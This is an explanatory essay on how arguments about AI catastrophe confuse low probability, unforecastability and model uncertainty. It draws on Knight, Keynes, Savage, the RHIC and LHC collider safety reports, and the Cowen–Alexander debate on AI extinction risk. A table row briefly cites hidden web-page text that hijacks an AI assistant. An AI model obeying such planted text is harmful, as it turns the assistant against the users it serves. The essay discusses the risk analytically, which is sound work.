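# Low probability, unforecastability and model uncertainty in arguments about AI risk

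## Three statements that sound alike: it is unlikely, it cannot be forecast, the model may be wrong

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe. The worst scenarios they describe are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Neither has ever happened, so nobody can determine the risk by counting past cases. People argue instead about probabilities, what anyone can forecast, and how far to trust a model.

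People arguing about AI risk often say that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, that nobody can forecast it, or that the models behind any estimate may be wrong. Because all three statements express doubt, a speaker can move from one to another within a sentence without noticing that the doubts are about different things.

Someone who calls an event unlikely is making a claim about the event, that it will probably not happen. They may give a small probability, such as 1 percent, or use a word like "far-fetched" that implies one. Calling an event unforecastable describes the forecasters' situation instead. No available model or track record covers the event, so a forecast of it has no basis, and nobody can check the method against similar cases.

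Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the theory, structure or assumptions behind an estimate are adequate. Parameter uncertainty is milder and concerns only the numbers that go into a model whose structure everyone accepts. An insurer who wonders whether two or three houses in a thousand burn down each year has parameter uncertainty. An insurer who wonders whether one fire could burn down a whole street has model uncertainty if the estimate assumes that houses burn independently of one another.

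### Everyday cases and AI cases

In a lottery where the player must match six numbers drawn from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible draws, so one ticket has a chance of about one in 14 million. A win is very unlikely, but the estimate is reliable because the lottery is easy to model.

Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, yet heads is not unlikely. The toss is still forecastable in the sense defined above, because the probability of one half is about as well established as any probability can be. An event can be unforecastable without being unlikely. For example, a country's parliament could easily hold more parties fifty years from now than it does today, but we have no mechanism or record from which to calculate the odds.

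Suppose a gambler suspects that a die is loaded. The usual calculation gives a six one chance in six, assuming the die is symmetrical. If it isn't, the real chance may be higher or lower, and the gambler can't tell which from the suspicion alone. Doubt about a model is a reason to be less confident in its output, but we need further evidence to know which way to correct it. However, a calculated probability that is already close to zero, as in the safety reports on particle colliders, can be too low by far more than it can be too high.

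Real arguments mix these conditions, and the mixtures are where people get confused.

| Judged unlikely? | Can anyone forecast it? | Is a model in doubt? | Everyday case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The odds, yes | No | One ticket winning a lottery jackpot | A text generator that picks words at random, by probabilities it has computed, producing a one-in-a-million word |
| No | The odds, yes; the single outcome, no | No | A fair coin landing heads | A user in a randomised trial getting the newer of two chatbots |
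| Yes | Partly | Yes | A "once in a century" flood, on rainfall records that may no longer fit the climate | A failure that testers saw once in 100,000 conversations, when real users may behave unlike testers |
| No | No | There is no model to doubt | More parties in parliament fifty years from now | AI leaving total employment higher in thirty years than it would otherwise have been |
| Yes, by the speaker | No | Yes, any model on offer | War in 2080 between two states that are now friendly neighbours | Human extinction caused by AI, for someone who puts it at 1 percent |
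| Nobody has made a judgement | No | Every model omits it | X-ray burns, to a doctor in 1880 | Hidden text on a web page that hijacks an AI assistant, to a programmer in 1980 |

The person in the extinction row is being consistent, since someone can sincerely think an outcome improbable while admitting that their estimate has little basis. But that admission can't justify the low estimate. The fact that nobody can forecast an outcome is not evidence that it won't happen, nor does it show that the danger must be large.

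The last two rows also show two kinds of unforecastability. In the first, people can describe an outcome but have no well-founded probability for it. In the second, nobody has described the outcome, so it is missing from every list of possibilities. People can argue about a described danger, plan for it and perhaps insure against it. But if a forecaster leaves an outcome off the list and the listed probabilities still add up to 100 percent, that total is too high.

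### Where a well-founded probability comes from

Fire insurance illustrates the ordinary method. Suppose an insurer has records of 10,000 houses, 20 of which burned down last year. Those houses are the reference class, the past cases that the insurer treats as similar enough to the next house to be informative. The base rate is the share of houses in that class that burned down, 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent.

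For a house worth £300,000 the insurer can then work out an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

(0.002 × £300,000) + (0.998 × £0) = £600

Each owner will lose either everything or nothing to fire, and £600 is the expected loss per policy. Over 10,000 such policies, the insurer should expect to pay out around £6 million, which a premium of £600 plus costs covers.

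Now suppose the next house has a thatched roof. Of the 10,000 houses, 500 were thatched and four of those burned, which gives a base rate of 0.8 percent and an expected loss of £2,400. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, but the results differ because each compares the house with a different group of houses. More arithmetic cannot settle which group is the right one.

The economist Frank Knight (1921) gives an example of how this goes wrong in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States, but this doesn't show that the Philippines were healthier. The general population is a mixture of ages and occupations whose death rates differ widely, so it is the wrong class to compare with an army.

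The problem is much worse for AI. Someone who classes advanced AI as a new technology will find no human extinctions in the reference class, while someone who classes it as a more capable species arriving among less capable ones will find many extinctions. Each can report a base rate, but that rate depends almost entirely on the choice of class.

### Knight's risk and uncertainty

Knight came to the subject by asking why profit exists. If business people knew the probability of every possible outcome, they could pool many ventures and turn the losses into a fixed cost, like rent. Competition would then push prices down to cost, leaving no profit. Since profit does exist, Knight reasoned, business must involve a kind of ignorance that pooling cannot remove.

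Knight sorted probability judgements by how alike the grouped cases behind them are. Throws of a die are alike in every way that matters, so a person can compute the chance of a six from general principles. This is *a priori* probability. Buildings differ, so only a count of past fires will give the chance of a fire, which is statistical probability. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory weighs whatever is measurable and arrives at an "estimate", but there are not enough similar decisions on record to show how often such estimates turn out right.

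In the following chapter Knight named the two sides of the distinction "risk" and "uncertainty." Risk is measurable, because the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases is available from calculation or statistics. Uncertainty applies when the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to form such a group.

Later writers often use "Knightian uncertainty" for a situation in which people can list the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, which is a sharper distinction than Knight's own. Knight counted the manufacturer's estimate as a third kind of probability, though a troublesome one, and held that real cases lie on a continuum because nothing is wholly unique or wholly like anything else. He also allowed that the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty has no practical effect on a person facing one isolated decision, who turns their opinion into odds and acts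 on them.

Two further remarks of Knight's bear on catastrophe. He observed that a sensible person hardly ever treats a decision as isolated, because good and bad luck can offset each other across decisions. The exception he named is a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction is that exception on the largest scale, because no later decision could recover the loss. Knight also listed the ways in which people differ in facing the future, and for completeness added occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it would hardly be fair to call them errors of judgement. He kept these unimagined events apart from the manufacturer's problem.

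Knight also noticed that the manufacturer makes two judgements, one about how the venture will go and another about how far to trust the first. The second can also be a probability, the chance that the first estimate is correct. This is close to what people now call model uncertainty. Someone who says only "one percent" may be confident in the method or may think the whole analysis could be wrong, and the listener can't tell which.

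### "We simply do not know"

John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line sixteen years later in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), a reply to critics of his economic theory. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in the relevant sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth in the society of 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters and that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability.

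The date of the article is worth noticing. Keynes published it in February 1937, and the European war began in September 1939. Anyone who had read "no calculable probability" as "probably not" would have drawn the wrong lesson from a perfectly defensible statement. (Of course, the outbreak of war does not show that the statement was wrong either. An event can happen without anybody having had good odds on it.)

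Keynes thought that people still have to decide when they are ignorant. The need to act makes us behave as though we had calculated an expected value, with each possible advantage and disadvantage multiplied by its probability. He thought people managed this by relying on flimsy conventions, which work for a while and then suddenly fail. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust that current prices and opinions have summed things up correctly, and copy everybody else.

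Keynes held in his earlier *Treatise on Probability* that many probabilities have no numerical value but that people can still sometimes rank them, as the article manuscript *De Finetti on Uncertainty* recounts. A person may reasonably think one danger more probable than another without being able to put a percentage on either.

### The case for a number on everything

In the late 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently rejected the idea that some describable events have no probability. Both treated probability as subjective, a number that expresses how strongly a particular person believes something and need not rest on observed frequencies. Ramsey thought that how far a person will act on a belief shows how strong it is, and that a bet is the obvious act to look at.

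*The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) describes a betting procedure that a psychologist can use to measure how strongly Mr B believes that it will rain tomorrow. Mr B names a number *q*, his betting quotient. The psychologist then chooses a stake *S*, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays *q* × *S*, and gets *S* back if it rains. Because he must name *q* before he knows whether *S* will be positive or negative, he has a reason to report his belief honestly.

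Suppose he names 0.3 and the stake is £10. He pays £3 for a bet that returns £10 if it rains. If the stake is minus £10, he instead receives £3 and owes £10 if it rains. He does not know which side of the bet he will be on, so he loses by naming a number above or below what he believes.

His betting quotients must also be coherent, meaning that no combination of stakes guarantees him a loss. If he names 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the psychologist can set a £10 stake on each. Mr B then pays £12 and gets back £10 whatever the weather, so he loses £2. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that quotients are coherent exactly when they obey the ordinary axioms of probability. So a person who is willing to bet on anything, but not to accept a guaranteed loss, has a probability for every event that anyone can describe to them.

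The statistician Leonard Savage built the idea into a general theory of choice. His best-known illustration, in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Choosing the saucer, despite the extra washing-up, reveals something about how likely the cook thinks a rotten egg is and how much the cook would mind losing the other five. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as though maximising an expected value, using probabilities that those preferences reveal.

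On this view Knight's distinction looks empty, because the manufacturer, too, would accept some odds on the new factory. But the theorem shows less than people sometimes infer from it. Coherence means that a person's probabilities agree with one another. As Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, it implies nothing about their accuracy. A roulette player who feels lucky may bet consistently on probabilities that don't match the wheel's. Likewise, one person who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 1 percent and another who puts it at 40 percent can both be coherent.

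We tell good probability estimates from bad ones by checking them against results. Gillies reports that de Finetti used to have his students name betting quotients on Italian football matches, and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football. Everyone could see this because the matches were played. Estimates of the probability of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there is no series of extinctions to compare them with and no one would survive one to settle the bet.

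De Finetti seems to have been less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, which draws on his untranslated Italian writings, he rejected Knight's sharp division between risk and uncertainty but conceded that the difference matters where sensible people disagree about a probability. The same manuscript cites experiments in which insurance premiums rose when the probability of loss was ambiguous, which suggests that people who price risk for a living treat an uncertain estimate of 1 percent differently from a firm one.

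The two camps are therefore closer than they sound. Knight and Keynes agreed that people who must act will act as if they had odds, and the subjectivists can grant that some odds rest on almost no evidence. They still disagree about how much weight a poorly supported number deserves, and much of the argument about AI risk is over the same question.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage also put a limit on his own theory. Taken literally, the theory has each person make one decision in a lifetime, by surveying every possible state of the world and choosing among all possible policies for living. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous". Nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. Instead, people carve out a "small world", a simplified problem with a manageable list of states and acts, and compare the acts within it before choosing. Savage admitted that he could give no general rule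 for choosing the small world and thought it largely a matter of judgement and experience.

Later authors have sometimes made the remark harsher than it was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, write that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the theory under uncertainty at all. In the book, Savage ridicules the life-sized plan, then defends the theory as a guide to smaller problems, including uncertain ones. Still, there is a good argument for restricting the theory to small problems. In Binmore's version, a person can make their beliefs consistent only by working out beforehand how they would respond to each thing they might learn. This is feasible in a small world, but in a large one the person will eventually learn something whose implications they never examined. The sensible response may then be to rethink the whole problem rather than just adjust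 the old probabilities.

Benk and Sokol's own example is a hiker using an AI navigation tool. At a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, the tool recommends the shorter path. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool correctly answered a small-world question about distance, but the hiker's actual problem included the storm.

The betting account can cover model uncertainty, provided that somebody can state the rival models. Suppose the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. Savage's remedy was to list four states, which combine whether the egg is good or rotten with whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. A person who doubts a theory can add that doubt to the list in the same way and give odds on it. The betting account can also cover Keynes's European war, but it cannot cover an event that nobody has thought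 of, because nobody can offer a bet on it.

An argument about AI catastrophe may start from low probability, unforecastability or model uncertainty and end with a claim about one of the others. A reader can test the argument by checking which of the three was shown and which was concluded.

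## The collider safety reports: a tiny calculated risk and the chance that the calculation is wrong

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists replied with some of the smallest probabilities anyone has given for a catastrophe. The physics behind these estimates was unusually good, so the case makes it easy to see how model uncertainty affects a small probability.

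The main fear was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb positively charged nuclei, and might continue until it had consumed the planet. People also worried that collisions might create black holes or trigger vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, starting a bubble that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

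### Using the Moon and the stars as evidence

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years, some with more energy than RHIC's collisions. The Moon is still there, so such collisions seem harmless.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this reasoning. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet produced in the collision would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's two beams collide head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

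They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in the gas from which stars form, and a star that took one in might eventually explode. Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would then contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars, which have had about 10 billion years to collect them, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars per galaxy each year. Astronomers observe fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets could not have added more than half as many again, or 0.0025 a year. So

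2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* < 0.0025, which gives *p* < 10⁻¹⁹

RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the annual risk below two in a billion. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

Brookhaven's own reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They listed four conditions that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet and gave reasons to think each unlikely. For vacuum decay, they put the risk at 2 × 10⁻³⁶ at most, because cosmic rays have made about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the region of space and time that could have affected us, and RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹.

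### What the critics found

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how people were reading these numbers and stressed that a bound is not an estimate. A risk "below two in a billion" may be zero, and Kent thought it was zero if current theory was right. But someone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would accept a risk as high as the bound. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, which for six billion people means 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

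The remark about 500 million years was a mistake. If the true risk were at the limit, a run of that length would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the official review contained a similar mistake, describing a bound of roughly one in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase after Kent complained.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), Kent had also considered how the bounds themselves could fail. One possibility was that a strangelet might last long enough to start consuming the Earth from inside a laboratory but decay before it could drift into a star. The supernova record would then be no evidence of safety. Nobody thought this likely, but to trust a bound of two in a billion, a reader must believe that the chance of each assumption behind it being wrong is about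 that small. Kent found no argument in either paper for such confidence.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out another gap. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so even if such catastrophes were common, every observer would be on a planet that had survived so far. This matters less for strangelets, because we would still be here to see other stars explode. A vacuum decay bubble travelling at the speed of light would give no warning, so the problem matters a great deal for the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, which had counted our own survival as evidence.

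Tegmark and Bostrom also proposed a way around this problem. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derived an upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years, which they used to calculate that the risk from accelerators is at most 10⁻¹² a year.

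Kent disputed this repair in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He argued that if planets face the same hazard in every year after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so we can't infer the hazard from the Earth's late formation. The repair may still work for vacuum decay, which could ruin a region of space before any planet formed there. Kent also made an error in his own 2003 paper, which misstated one of the RHIC bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015.

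None of these mistakes showed that RHIC was dangerous, but careful people who took the question seriously were making errors far more often than once in a billion attempts.

### From the report's probability to the reader's

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the problem into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe, full stop. The argument is either sound or unsound, so

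P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Then

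P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

The formula also applies to a report that calls the catastrophe impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, but P(X) need not be. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that officials at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had instructions to describe the probability of disaster at their new collider as zero rather than very small.

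To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Hospitals get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time. Calculating the strangelet bound took about 30 steps, and even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake.

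These comparisons are loose, because physics papers differ from drug charts and many errors don't change the conclusion, but they don't need to be precise. In the example above, the chance of a flaw would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million before the report's own figure mattered as much as the chance that the report is wrong.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three. An argument is sound only if its background theory is adequate (T), the model built from that theory is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). If slips in calculation are independent of the rest,

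P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Someone who is 99 percent sure of the theory, 95 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 98 percent sure of the calculation should be only about 92 percent sure of the argument.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They made this mistake even though they knew the stakes were high. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

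Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He worked out from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat, so checking his model against the physics of the day would not have revealed the error. An error in calculation caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

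The usual division between model and parameter uncertainty leaves out calculation errors, which are the easiest to catch because a second team can redo the calculation. A missing piece of theory may stay hidden until someone discovers it, as also happened with the colliders. As Johnson recounts, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, might make one if space has extra dimensions.

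### The LHC's layers of argument

CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), came out shortly before the LHC started up. It estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of 10³¹ complete LHC programmes across the universe, and concluded that black holes from the collider "present no conceivable danger". For the details it relied on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), whose argument has several layers, each designed to hold if the previous one fails.

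On the standard view, such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. Giddings and Mangano considered what would happen if they didn't. Most of the black holes would carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made the same charged black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without doing visible harm. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, which is hard to arrange because the two processes depend on much the same physics.

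Finally, they supposed that stable, neutral black holes exist anyway. How fast one grows depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed white dwarfs (dense, burnt-out stars), but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every distance.

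Ord and colleagues praised this design. Three independent arguments that each have a one in 100 chance of failing have a one in a million chance of all failing. But if they all depend on an assumption that has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 1,000. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that the arguments about evaporation and charge rely on some of the same quantum theory. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's review also worked in its theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper the review relied on. Johnson thinks ties like these are a reason for courts to be sceptical.

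Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC reports sufficient by themselves. Suppose, they wrote, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then be no more than

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

If the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, dividing the limit by 0.0001 gives 0.0015, so the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be at most 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

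This step is more open to challenge than the formula. A flaw in the safety case would not by itself make the collider dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made the same point about RHIC: the odd assumptions that void the cosmic-ray bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. For the LHC to be dangerous, gravity would still have to be far stronger at short distances than standard theory allows, and the black holes would have to be stable, neutral and quick to grow. Even after hearing of a flaw, a physicist might give the strong gravity one chance in 20 and all the other conditions together one in 50. That puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, and the physicist can accept the experiment. Ord and colleagues could fairly reply that someone should have written those reasons down.

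Physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson, and no catastrophe occurred. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because nobody would have survived a rapid disaster to record it.

### Which way doubt moves an estimate

The formula is a weighted average, so P(X) always lies between the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound and the probability if it isn't. Doubt about an argument therefore pulls its estimate towards what one would believe on learning that the argument fails. This may differ from what one would believe without the argument, because its failure may itself be bad news. Such doubt raises very small estimates and lowers very large ones, but may hardly change those in the middle. In Ord and colleagues' example, a 10 percent risk becomes 10.001 percent.

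Suppose one person argues that the chance of human extinction from AI is one in a million, and another argues that it is 95 percent. A reader would put the chance at 2 percent, a figure used only for illustration, if either argument failed. The third row adds a moderate estimate for comparison.

| Argument's conclusion | Reader's probability, given a 10% chance of a flaw | Reader's probability, given a 40% chance of a flaw |
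|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 86% | 58% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

With a 10 percent chance of a flaw, the probability in the confident dismissal becomes (0.000001 × 0.9) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.002, and the probability in the forecast of doom becomes (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.857. The first rises by a factor of about 2,000 but by only 0.2 percentage points, while the second falls by about a tenth, or 9.3 percentage points. Someone who raises model uncertainty against only one kind of estimate is applying the rule selectively.

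The result depends heavily on the reader's 2 percent, which the formula can't provide. If the reader's probability without the argument were one in 100,000, a 10 percent chance of a flaw would raise the dismissal's estimate only to about two in a million. If that probability were 50 percent, the result would be 5 percent.

The LHC's risk depends partly on how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. Johnson uses error rates from other sciences to suggest that CERN's assessment has perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that any upper bound on the risk must allow for this. He is right about the upper bound, but the actual risk would reach it only if a flaw in the assessment guaranteed the end of the world. Johnson himself says that an error would not show the collider to be dangerous.

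### Objections to the method

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it. Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The estimate falls by one in a trillion if a flaw would mean that the catastrophe is impossible, but rises by one in a thousand if a flaw would mean that it is certain. The objection that the true risk could just as well be lower than the report's figure is therefore weak here, though it does succeed against estimates in the middle of the probability range, where the correction may go either way.

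Another worry is that the method would rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any argument that it won't could contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil would do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster, and the two expected losses cancel. Strangelets are different because physicists had described, step by step, how one might consume the planet. The reply doesn't settle the many cases between pencils and strangelets, or how small a risk must be before people may ignore it.

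The method also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues could be wrong. They accept this and do the sum. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value after all. The report's one in a billion then becomes

(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000001

This is one in ten million, still about a hundred times the report's figure. The method makes a difference unless the reader is extremely sure that it is wrong.

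### What does not carry over to AI

The collider physicists had tested theories and an enormous natural record of similar collisions. Advanced AI has no such record, and nobody has calculated a tiny probability of AI catastrophe from well-tested laws. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a certain technology.

A small probability can sound as if someone calculated it when no one did. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent reviewed the Los Alamos analysis and found good physical arguments against the danger, but nothing from which anyone could have derived such a figure.

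The formula is also easy to misapply to AI forecasts. When a forecaster says 1 percent after weighing everything they know, including the chance that their reasoning is wrong, that number is already an estimate of P(X). Correcting it for model uncertainty would count the same doubt twice. The correction applies when someone takes a one-in-a-million figure from a single argument, such as the claim that people can always switch a computer off, without asking how likely that argument is to be wrong.

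## Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander: does radical uncertainty make AI safe?

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in March 2023 that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. His post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, appeared on his blog Marginal Revolution, and the Free Press, an online newspaper, reprinted it that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was treating ignorance about a danger as a reason to feel safe.

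### Cowen's argument

Cowen began by arguing that the recent past has been unusual. During the lifetimes of most living Americans, the United States has dominated much of the world and no technology has radically changed how people live. He expected AI to radically change how people live, and thought American dominance might end soon too. He expected a large amount of harm, but thought the good would considerably outweigh it.

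Cowen's evidence was historical. Nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea what it would lead to. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Yet anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either. Cowen concluded that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but no one is good at predicting its later effects.

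Cowen therefore declined to debate the case for AI doom step by step. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely", and called extinction by AI a distant possibility, just like every other future. In his view, intelligent people come to believe in doom because destroying is easier than creating, which makes the end of the world easier to describe in advance than how a society will hold together. He thought that the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become, and that they talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability".

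Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that forgoing AI would not avoid upheaval, because the calm period is ending anyway, and that society should ask what it will get in return. He argued that AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, while waiting might leave the lead to China. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", although he supported work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and had funded some of it.

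Most of Cowen's argument does not claim that AI is safe. The problem is that it moves from "no one can foresee those futures", which is about unforecastability, to the statement that every specific scenario is unlikely, which is about low probability.

### The alien starship

Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, so he too thought survival was more likely. He called Cowen's mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He wasn't sure how Cowen got from uncertainty to safety, so he considered three possible arguments and tested them by imagining that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth.

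Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should keep our estimate of the risk very low until someone gives a strong argument for raising it. But no alien starship has ever come to Earth, so there is no base rate for them, and if one were approaching, few people would conclude that it was harmless. Nobody has built AI more capable than humans either, so there is no base rate for that.

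People who look instead for a similar class of events must again choose, this time between new technologies and more capable species. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture. None of them killed everyone, which suggests a base rate near zero. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one in the human line, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. He says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a base rate near 100 percent. Users of LessWrong, a website where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, call arguing over which class to use "reference class tennis".

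Neither count is strong. A species can die out for reasons other than its successor, and a hundred safe inventions prove less than they seem to. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would have been

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The record is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 percent per invention. As with the colliders, a failure would have left nobody to record it. Past inventions could still support a low estimate for AI if someone showed that AI shares whatever made them survivable, but Cowen did not try to show this.

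Alexander's second reconstruction takes up Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries. They might be long dead, or want to buy uranium, or be on their way to Venus. If someone lists a hundred possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the danger seems to be 1 percent, and adding a hundred harmless possibilities would halve it. Alexander objects that the items on such a list need not be equally likely or equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires them to bring us gingerbread.

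The probabilities of unlikely scenarios also add up. Suppose there are a hundred scenarios with a probability of 1 percent each, and everyone dies in 40 of them, by different means. Each scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, but the probability of extinction is 40 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a related objection. He thinks most paths lead to extinction once machines are more intelligent than people, work faster and can copy themselves, so extinction does not depend on one narrow story coming true.

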